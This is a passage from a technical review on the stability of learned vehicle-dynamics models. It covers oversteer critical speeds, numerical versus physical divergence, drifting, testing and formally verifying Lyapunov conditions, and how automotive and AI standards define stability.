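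At 40 m/s, the growing part of the motion increases by a factor of 1.031 every 0.1 seconds. Suppose a stability constraint limits a model's factor to 0.99. If the lateral velocity starts at 0.1 m/s, after five seconds the true value is 0.47 m/s and rising, while the model predicts 0.06 m/s and falling.

The critical speed also changes with tyre stiffness. If the rear cornering stiffness falls by 10%, the critical speed drops from 36 to 28.9 m/s, so a car that was stable at 30 m/s becomes unstable. If the front stiffness falls by 20% instead, the front and rear leverages are equal and there is no critical speed. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) calculates tyre stiffness from friction and wheel loads, and compares the car's speed with the resulting critical speed during driving.

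Adding a trailer can lower the threshold much further. Above 7.5 m/s (27 km/h), the simulated car and trailer in *Model-Based Trailer-Sway Suppression for Autonomous Passenger Vehicles* (2026) diverge without oscillating when the load is towards the front. That is far below normal towing speeds, so either drivers correct the divergence without noticing or the model's parameters are unusual.

### Physical and numerical instability

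A rollout can also diverge because its time steps are too long, as in the earlier examples with Euler's method. In the bicycle model this happens at low speed, because the damping terms contain 1/U and grow large. At 1 m/s, the eigenvalues of the example car are about −98 and −126 per second, so Euler's method with steps of 0.1 seconds multiplies the faster-decaying part of the solution by about 1 − 12.6 = −11.6 at each step. For this car and step length, rollouts diverge at any speed below about 7 m/s.

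Shortening the time step distinguishes the two cases. At 1 m/s, the divergence disappears once the steps are shorter than 0.016 seconds. At 40 m/s, the deviation still grows by about 3% every 0.1 seconds, however short the steps are. A stability constraint that suppresses the growth at both speeds removes a numerical error at 1 m/s, but it makes the model misrepresent the vehicle at 40 m/s.

Zhan and colleagues remove the numerical problem without constraining the physics. They calculate the next lateral velocity from a tyre force that depends on that same next velocity, and do the same for yaw rate. With linear tyres, each equation has a simple solution whose denominator is no longer zero when the car stops. For the oversteering car at 40 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds, their formula gives growth of 2.4% per step instead of 3.1%. It also gives a critical speed of exactly 36 m/s for any step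 length.

Their stability check has an error, though. They report that the matrix for lateral velocity and yaw rate has a norm of at most 1 at speeds up to 25 m/s. With their own parameters, one of its entries is about −1.5 at 25 m/s and steps of 0.1 seconds, so the norm exceeds 1. Rescaling the state by multiplying the yaw rate by 7.5 repairs the argument, because the largest row sum of absolute values then stays below 1 up to 34 m/s for every step length. Their test car understeers, so its linear model is also physically stable at every speed.

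Some oscillations near standstill are physical, not numerical errors. *Semilinear single-track vehicle models with distributed tyre friction dynamics* (Romano, Aamo and colleagues, 2026) models how the rubber deforms along the patch where the tyre touches the road. The model reproduces micro-shimmy, a vibration that earlier experiments have confirmed and simpler tyre models miss. It typically appears below 0.5 m/s. At high speed, the linearized model behaves like the ordinary bicycle model, and only oversteering cars diverge without oscillating.

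### When a small disturbance decides the outcome

Adding a driver can make even an understeering car unstable. STAVE's *Bifurcation Theory Applied to Vehicle System Dynamics*, a report from an Italian research project, combines a bicycle model with a driver who reacts after a delay. Every combination of car and driver in the model develops a growing oscillation above some speed. The oscillation starts at a Hopf bifurcation, where the real part of a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues becomes positive. The bifurcation disappears if the delay shrinks to zero.

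Below that speed, straight driving is stable only against limited disturbances. The boundary between recovery and loss of control contains an unstable repeating motion. Nearby trajectories approach this motion, then either return to straight driving or spin. In one simulated example at 120 km/h, the driver recovers from a gust that gives the car a lateral velocity of 1.8 m/s, but loses control at 1.95 m/s. STAVE also compared the calculated boundary with runs by human drivers in a driving simulator, and the boundary broadly separated the recoveries from the failures.

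A contracting model cannot reproduce both runs, because it would bring the two trajectories together, while in reality one car drives on and the other spins. A correct model would predict very different outcomes from these slightly different starting states. This objection applies to models that include the driver, such as a latent model that learns from human driving and predicts without steering as an input. If steering is an input, it differs between the two runs, and a contracting model may be able to represent both.

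### Drifting near an unstable equilibrium

Racing and stunt drivers deliberately use unstable motion. In a drift, the rear tyres are at their limit of grip, the car moves partly sideways, and the driver may steer against the bend. *Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars* (2017) lists the steady motions of a model of a small race car and finds that normal and understeering motion is stable but drifting is not. *Adaptive Learning-based Model Predictive Control Strategy for Drift Vehicles* (2025) describes two drift equilibria outside the region where a car is stable. Both are saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others, so the controller has to keep correcting the car's motion to stay near them.

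A controller can start drifting without being instructed to. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) describes a learning predictive controller that moves from grip driving to drifting over repeated laps as it optimizes for faster progress. If its model had always predicted that large sideslip angles return towards zero, the controller would have miscalculated the effects of its commands in a drift.

Learned models are attractive for drifting because, as *A Learning-based Planning and Control Framework for Inertia Drift Vehicles* (2025) points out, drift equilibria are hard to calculate accurately when the motion is very nonlinear and conditions change. But a global stability constraint misrepresents the vehicle under these same conditions.

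### Constraining less of the model

One remedy is to represent the instability in a physical model and constrain only a learned correction. *GP-enhanced Autonomous Drifting Framework using ADMM-based iLQR* (2025) has a suitable structure. A bicycle model predicts total speed, sideslip angle and yaw rate, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, learns the remaining error. The paper does not constrain the correction, but an engineer could limit its slope. In the scalar model ẋ = 0.31x + c(x), a correction c with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 leaves the growth rate between 0.21 and 0.41, so it cannot turn a predicted spin into a predicted recovery. The same limit prevents the model from fitting a car whose true growth rate is 0.6, and the model's rollouts still diverge.

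Another option is to require the prediction error to shrink, rather than the car's motion. Suppose the car follows z(t+1) = 1.03z(t), and the model adds 0.2 times the difference between the measured and predicted states at each step. The error is then multiplied by 1.03 − 0.2 = 0.83 per step, so it decays even though the car is unstable. This works only while measurements arrive. A planner's rollout has none, so the error there grows by 3% per step.

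The stabilizable models described earlier apply the stability constraint to the car and a controller together. At 40 m/s, the example car becomes stable if the controller steers against the yaw rate by 0.1 rad for every rad/s. The eigenvalues change from +0.31 and −5.93 to −1.03 and −9.39, and the loop remains stable with a delay of up to about 0.7 seconds. The guarantee holds only for this controller. When a planner tries other steering sequences, the rollouts may diverge, as the real car would.

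A model can also have several equilibria and still keep every rollout bounded. Let x be a scaled sideslip angle with

ẋ = −x + x³ − 0.1x⁵.

Straight driving at x = 0 is stable, and so are two sliding motions at x = ±2.98. Between them lie unstable equilibria at ±1.06. A start at 1.05 returns to zero, while a start at 1.07 ends at 2.98. The function

V(x) = x²/2 − x⁴/4 + x⁶/60

falls everywhere except at the five equilibria and grows without limit for large x, so every rollout settles at one of them. V has three minima, which rules out the convex networks that Manek and Kolter use. The model gives up incremental stability as well, because starts on either side of 1.06 have to separate.

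### Guarantees for a region of states and speeds

A more modest guarantee covers only states from which the car recovers. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (Gulisano and Gabiccini, 2025) calculates a region of such states for a car and driver at 90 km/h on a straight road. The model has seven state variables, including the steering angle and its first two time derivatives, and the driver reacts after 0.2 seconds.

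The method searches for a polynomial Lyapunov function V. It writes the required inequalities as sums of squares, which can never be negative, and solves a series of convex problems. If V is at most 1 at the current state, the car returns to straight driving and its tyres stay within set slip limits on the way. Checking this condition while driving requires only one evaluation of V.

The calculation took about five minutes on a laptop for each of two cars, one oversteering and one understeering, with up to 57,007 variables in a single step. To keep it manageable, Gulisano and Gabiccini limited V to degree four and replaced the tyre curves with cubic polynomials, which fit only up to 95% of the maximum force. The proof therefore applies to the approximate model of the car. They compared the region with ten-second simulations of the original equations. For the oversteering car, the two agreed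 closely in lateral velocity and yaw rate, except near the corners. For the understeering car, the slip limits excluded many states from which the simulated car recovered.

A learned model could do the same by requiring V to fall inside the region and leaving the network unconstrained outside it. The engineer would then need to know when the car leaves the region, and to set the region's limits with a margin. For the example car, a guarantee for speeds up to 30 m/s would be false once the rear tyres had lost 10% of their stiffness. Changes in speed are also hard to handle, because using a separate V for each speed brings back the switching problem.

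The region also has to cover every state variable. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) studies a filter that overrides the steering to keep the sideslip angle below a limit. In a linear bicycle model that is stable without the filter, a filtered car that starts with zero sideslip recovers only if its initial yaw rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the sideslip angle stays within its limit, but the filter steers harder and harder and the yaw rate diverges.

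### A known bias or an unpredictable divergence

Defenders of hard constraints can reply that a known bias is easier to manage than divergence that could occur anywhere. An engineer who knows that a model always predicts recovery can stop using it near the critical speed. With an unconstrained network, a rollout might diverge at 50 km/h on a dry road, and nobody would know in advance which commands cause it.

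This reply is partly right. At 40 m/s, an unconstrained network might learn a factor of 1.08 per step instead of the true 1.031. From a lateral velocity of 0.1 m/s, it would then predict 4.7 m/s after five seconds, when the true value is 0.47 m/s. The stable model predicts 0.06 m/s, which is much closer. But only the unconstrained network correctly predicts that the car loses stability, and a planner that relies on the stable model could choose a manoeuvre that ends in a spin.

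The bias is also manageable only if the engineer knows its size, and the rapid fading of DynaNet's latent state shows that the engineer may not. The bias may be acceptable for a controller that measures the car every 0.05 seconds and relies mainly on the first half second of each rollout. In the example, the stable model predicts 0.095 m/s after half a second, and the true value is 0.117 m/s. A driving policy trained entirely in the model's rollouts has no real measurements to offset the bias. Every slide in its training would correct itself, so nothing would train it to countersteer.

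## Testing and certifying the stability of a trained model

An unconstrained network can represent a car that spins, but the engineer must then determine which rollouts diverge and whether the real car would do the same. Engineers can test the model at a single state or try to prove that a property holds for every state in a region. In the table, n is the number of latent variables in the model.

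| Test | What goes in | What it establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian eigenvalues | One state | At an equilibrium, whether very small disturbances grow | About n³ operations |
| Finite-time growth rate | One rollout | The largest growth of a very small disturbance along that rollout | A few extra passes through the rollout |
| Paired rollouts | Two slightly different inputs or starting states | A lower limit on the model's sensitivity | Two rollouts per pair, but covering all pairs takes exponentially many |
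| Formal verification | The network, a Lyapunov function and a region | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | Exponential in n in the worst case |

### Jacobian eigenvalues

The automatic differentiation that supplies gradients for training can also compute a trained model's Jacobian at any state. At an equilibrium, the Jacobian's eigenvalues show whether very small disturbances grow or fade, but not how large a disturbance the model can recover from.

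Wang, Chen and Thuerey (2026), in *A neural operator framework for data-driven discovery of stability and receptivity*, trained a small network on 100 simulated trajectories of a three-variable model of the flow behind a cylinder. The model has an unstable equilibrium with a stable cycle around it. At the equilibrium, the network's largest eigenvalues were 1.0038 ± 0.0502i, which match the true values to four decimal places. Their magnitude is 1.005, so a disturbance grows by 0.5% per step.

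The eigenvector of an unstable eigenvalue, called the instability mode, shows which combination of variables grows. For the oversteering car at 40 m/s, this mode combines a slide of 1 m/s to the left with a yaw rate of 0.074 rad/s to the right. An engineer can check whether a learned model of that car has the same mode and growth rate.

To test the cycle, Wang and colleagues multiplied the network's Jacobians in order over one lap. The eigenvalues of the product were 0.9998, 0.2758 and 0, compared with true values of 1, 0.2772 and 0. A displacement off the cycle therefore shrinks by 72% per lap, while a shift along the cycle persists. Eigenvalues at separate points would have given the wrong answer, because in the true equations all eigenvalues of the continuous-time Jacobian have negative real parts at every point of the cycle. This would suggest that every displacement fades.

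A 64-dimensional latent state has a Jacobian with only 4,096 entries. The largest simulated flow that Wang and colleagues studied has about 200,000 variables, so its Jacobian would have about 40 billion entries. They reduced the state to the 100 patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and argue that this usually preserves the most important modes. This might not hold for a car, because if the recordings rarely contain a spin, the reduction could discard the patterns that describe it.

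### Growth along a rollout

The finite-time growth rate measures how fast the most sensitive small disturbance grows over k steps:

(1/k) ln ‖J(k) … J(2)J(1)‖,

where J(1) to J(k) are the Jacobians along the rollout and the norm is the spectral norm. For the earlier constant matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), the rate is +0.30 per step over ten steps and −0.04 over a hundred. For a planner with a ten-step horizon, the first rate is the relevant one.

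An engineer can estimate this rate without storing any Jacobian. Automatic differentiation can carry a single disturbance forwards through the rollout and then backwards, and repeating this several times usually finds the direction in which disturbances grow most. The estimate applies only to very small disturbances around one rollout.

*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a model's largest Jacobian eigenvalue before any rollout. The paper examines 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test problem with chaotic solutions. Models that predict the next state directly tended to have eigenvalues well above 1 and diverged quickly. Models that predict a rate of change and integrate it had eigenvalues very close to 1, and their errors grew roughly in proportion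 to the number of steps.

How close an eigenvalue must be to 1 depends on the time step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, an eigenvalue of 1.01 doubles a disturbance every 0.7 seconds. Eigenvalues close to 1 can also result from a mistake in the model. The true equation damps its finest ripples so strongly that a simple Euler step of the same length would overshoot by a factor of about 1,000, but the learned rates change a disturbance by only about 0.001 per step. Ainslie and colleagues explain that the networks learn a rate of change that is too smooth at fine scales, so the eigenvalues are close to 1 partly because the model misses some of the physics.

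Conversely, a high growth rate may be correct. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) describes a model of the same equation whose one-step error is 0.4% but whose normalized error passes 50% within four steps. If every step adds the same error and magnifies the existing error by the same factor, that factor must be at least 4.6. The paper points out that a diverging rollout looks the same whether the model makes large new errors or magnifies old ones too much. Methods that restrain the Jacobian assume the second cause without testing for it.

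The check requires knowing the real system's growth rate. A learned growth factor of 1.031 per 0.1 seconds is correct for the oversteering car at 40 m/s but wrong at 20 m/s, where the car is stable. Without a physical model or recordings of the car near its limits, an engineer cannot tell whether the learned factor is correct.

### Paired rollouts

A model's Jacobian cannot reveal a jump in its output. In the earlier scalar model whose coefficient switches from −0.9 to 0.9 at z = 1, the Jacobian has size 0.9 on both sides of the jump. Running the model from 0.999 and 1.001 does reveal the jump.

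The right pair is hard to find. If the first state is random between −5 and 5 and the second is 0.002 higher, only one pair in 5,000 has one state on each side of the jump. A test with 1,000 random pairs would miss the jump 82% of the time.

Random changes also tend to understate smooth sensitivity. A plan with 50 steps of steering and throttle contains 100 numbers. If the model reacts strongly to only one pattern of change in those numbers, a random change of the same total size typically contains about a tenth of that pattern, so the test shows about a tenth of the worst effect. A gradient search can find the pattern, as in the F-16 tests of recurrent equilibrium networks, but it may miss a jump because the gradient does not indicate that one is near.

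Passing many random tests is still useful evidence. If 10,000 independent pairs show no failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But for a car that makes ten predictions a second, that rate would mean up to about 11 failures an hour. The estimate also holds only if driving conditions occur as often on the road as they did in the test.

### Proving a Lyapunov condition over a region

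Formal verification replaces samples with bounds that hold throughout a region. Take the model f(z) = 0.9z with V(z) = z². For every z between two positive numbers a < b, V(z) is at least a² and V(f(z)) is at most 0.81b². If a > 0.9b, these bounds prove that V(f(z)) < V(z) throughout the interval. The interval from 0.1 to 1 fails this test, although V does decrease there. Dividing it into 22 pieces that each satisfy a > 0.9b proves the decrease for the whole interval.

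Going from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 22 more pieces, and no finite number of pieces reaches zero. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium or accept a small tolerance. For a smooth network, the engineer can use the Jacobian at the equilibrium to prove stability in the omitted neighbourhood, provided they also prove that the linear approximation is accurate enough throughout it.

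In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how one such tool handles whole networks. α,β-CROWN bounds each nonlinear operation above and below with straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, a ReLU lies between the lines 0 and 0.5x + 0.5. The tool combines these lines through all the layers into one linear lower bound on the quantity that must be positive. This is usually much tighter than bounding each term separately, as in the example above, because the linear bound accounts for variables that several terms share.

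The tool first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a bound for the whole region, splits the region wherever the bound is inconclusive, and repeats. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown", which does not show whether the model is stable.

For a model with next state g(x), the engineer chooses a box, a limit ρ on V and a minimum rate of decrease κ. Every x in the box with V(x) < ρ must then satisfy

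V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), with g(x) also in the box.

The second requirement matters because V might rise outside the box. Together, the requirements guarantee that every rollout starting in the box with V below ρ stays there and approaches the equilibrium. This holds for rollouts of any length, although the tool checks only single steps.

Tolerances weaken this result. The tutorial's introductory example has κ = 0.1 and lets V exceed the limit by up to 0.000001 at each step, so it proves only that V eventually falls to about 0.00001. That may be acceptable if a V this small corresponds to a negligible lateral velocity.

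Li and colleagues also show how to include a disturbance w. The condition becomes

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can raise V. If ψ never exceeds 0.05 and κ = 0.1, V eventually settles at or below 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so ρ must be at least 0.5. Treating steering and throttle as disturbances gives a bound for every command sequence within their limits, much like the ISS bound.

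The tool verifies contraction by checking pairs of nearby states instead of single states. This doubles the number of variables, so a 64-dimensional model becomes a 128-dimensional problem. Verified contraction rules out jumps between neighbouring states, which the Lyapunov condition permits.

### How far verification scales

The number of pieces needed to cover a region evenly grows exponentially with dimension, as does the number of samples. Tools avoid most of this work by splitting only where necessary, but their run times still rise steeply.

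*Hyperlyve* (Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of a Lyapunov network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat surface, and these surfaces divide the state space into regions in which V is linear. The method proves that V is positive by checking only the corners of the regions, and tests whether V falls by searching each region for the state where V decreases most slowly. The table shows its run times on a simple system in which every variable decays independently.

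| State variables | Regions | Hyperlyve | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 s | 4.7 s |
| 4 | 16 | 3.8 s | 13.7 s |
| 6 | 64 | 5.5 s | 29.2 s |
| 8 | 256 | 17.6 s | 130 s |
| 10 | 1,024 | 115 s | 740 s |

Hyperlyve takes 6.5 times as long with ten variables as with eight. Even if its time only doubled with each further variable, 64 variables would take about 66 billion years.

The number of regions can matter more than the number of variables. For two coupled oscillators with four variables in total, one candidate V with 80 neurons had 876,655 regions. Hyperlyve took 1,519 seconds to accept it, while α,β-CROWN had no result after two hours. On a candidate with 50 neurons, Hyperlyve found three counterexamples in 390 seconds. α,β-CROWN resolved most of that problem but had not finished the last part after examining 136 million pieces.

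The comparison is not entirely fair, because Hyperlyve's test for the decrease in V is weaker. Its optimizer is guaranteed to find the worst state in a region only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Wayment and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to replace the optimizer with a formal method. Until then, an accepted V means a thorough search found no counterexample, which is not a proof. The tests also use known equations, and a learned dynamics network would add its own nonlinearities.

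*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interval bounds often become useless over large regions, and that solvers that reason exactly about logical formulas scale poorly. Its own method still has to divide the region into pieces, but it limits the network's curvature so that the value and slope at the centre of a piece give a bound for the whole piece. Larger pieces can therefore pass.

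For a driving model, complete verification is therefore realistic mainly for a small state, such as lateral velocity, yaw rate and a few other variables. A model with an image encoder or a large latent state would need either a structure that divides the verification problem into small parts or a design that guarantees stability by construction.

### Training on conditions at sampled states

Verification works better if training has already made the condition hold with a margin. In the Caltech thesis *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, Jimenez Rodriguez (2026) samples states and penalizes violations of Lyapunov or barrier conditions at those states, which avoids simulating long trajectories during training. The guarantee follows if the conditions hold throughout the relevant region, but as the sine example showed, zero penalty at the samples does not prove that they do.

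One of the thesis's methods checks that the state can never leave a given set. It samples the set's boundary and verifies that the conditions hold everywhere on it, including between the samples. Checking the boundary is enough because a continuous trajectory has to cross it to leave. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space, which reduces the work, but the result does not show that the state settles inside the set.

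Jimenez Rodriguez applied this method to a controller for a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, whose physical parameters could each vary by 2%. In a separate project, a hopping robot completed over 3,000 hops across stairs, ramps and narrow bridges. That is strong practical evidence, but even 3,000 independent hops without a fall would be consistent with a failure rate of about one in 1,000.

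Random samples can also miss the region that matters. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the states from which a controlled pole on a cart recovers fill less than 1% of the training box. Nearly all random points would fall outside this region, so the method chooses points on both sides of its estimated boundary. It then searches for violations, retrains on them and passes the result to the verifier α,β-CROWN. On the systems that both could verify, α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a solver for formulas with real numbers.

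### What standards mean by stability

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A network that diverges while its hardware and software run as designed does not fit this description well. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles more directly and calls for a safety argument supported by evidence. That evidence could include a Lyapunov proof, along with tests of the data, the sensors and the whole vehicle.

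ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It uses "stability" to mean that an output stays the same, or within limits, over a chosen range of inputs. This is a property of a single evaluation of the network. For example, the model z(t+1) = 1.1z(t) turns an input change of 0.01 into an output change of 0.011, which could easily be within the limits, but over a fifty-step rollout the same change grows to 1.17.

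The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "stability" in two senses in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024. A learning algorithm is stable if slightly different training data produce a similar model, and a trained model is stable if slightly different inputs produce similar outputs. EASA treats robustness in adverse conditions separately. The paper is non-binding guidance for aviation.

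Driving research has a similar ambiguity. In *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, Grigorescu and Zaha (2025) observe that work on end-to-end and reinforcement-learning systems usually examines whether training converges, not whether the closed loop is stable. Training can converge to a controller that makes the car swing from side to side.

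UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, assesses the vehicle as a whole through audits and driving tests. These can reveal an unstable control loop, whatever its cause. But a successful drive covers only a sample of conditions, and feedback may keep the vehicle stable even when the learned model's long rollouts diverge.

### Stability under changing data

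Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, note that recent work based on causality defines stability mainly as invariance to changes in the data after training. Control engineers apply the word to systems that evolve over time. Ullrich and colleagues argue that invariance alone is insufficient now that AI systems include recurrent world models, which evolve over time.

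Ullrich and colleagues propose a framework called data control, which would give AI engineers general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity. It would also distinguish static, non-stationary and dynamic systems, and engineers would later work out more specific definitions for each class. Ullrich and colleagues caution that control theory does not transfer directly, because a neural network describes a system only implicitly and AI covers many more kinds of data. A controller also acts on its system, whereas most AI systems are only exposed to their environment.

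A learned dynamics model can have either kind of stability without the other. A contracting model trained on dry roads is still contracting on ice, but its predictions there may be badly wrong. A one-step predictor may be equally accurate on dry and icy roads and still diverge in a long rollout on both. Retraining the contracting model on winter data may correct its predictions on ice, but the engineer then has to repeat any stability proof for the new weights.
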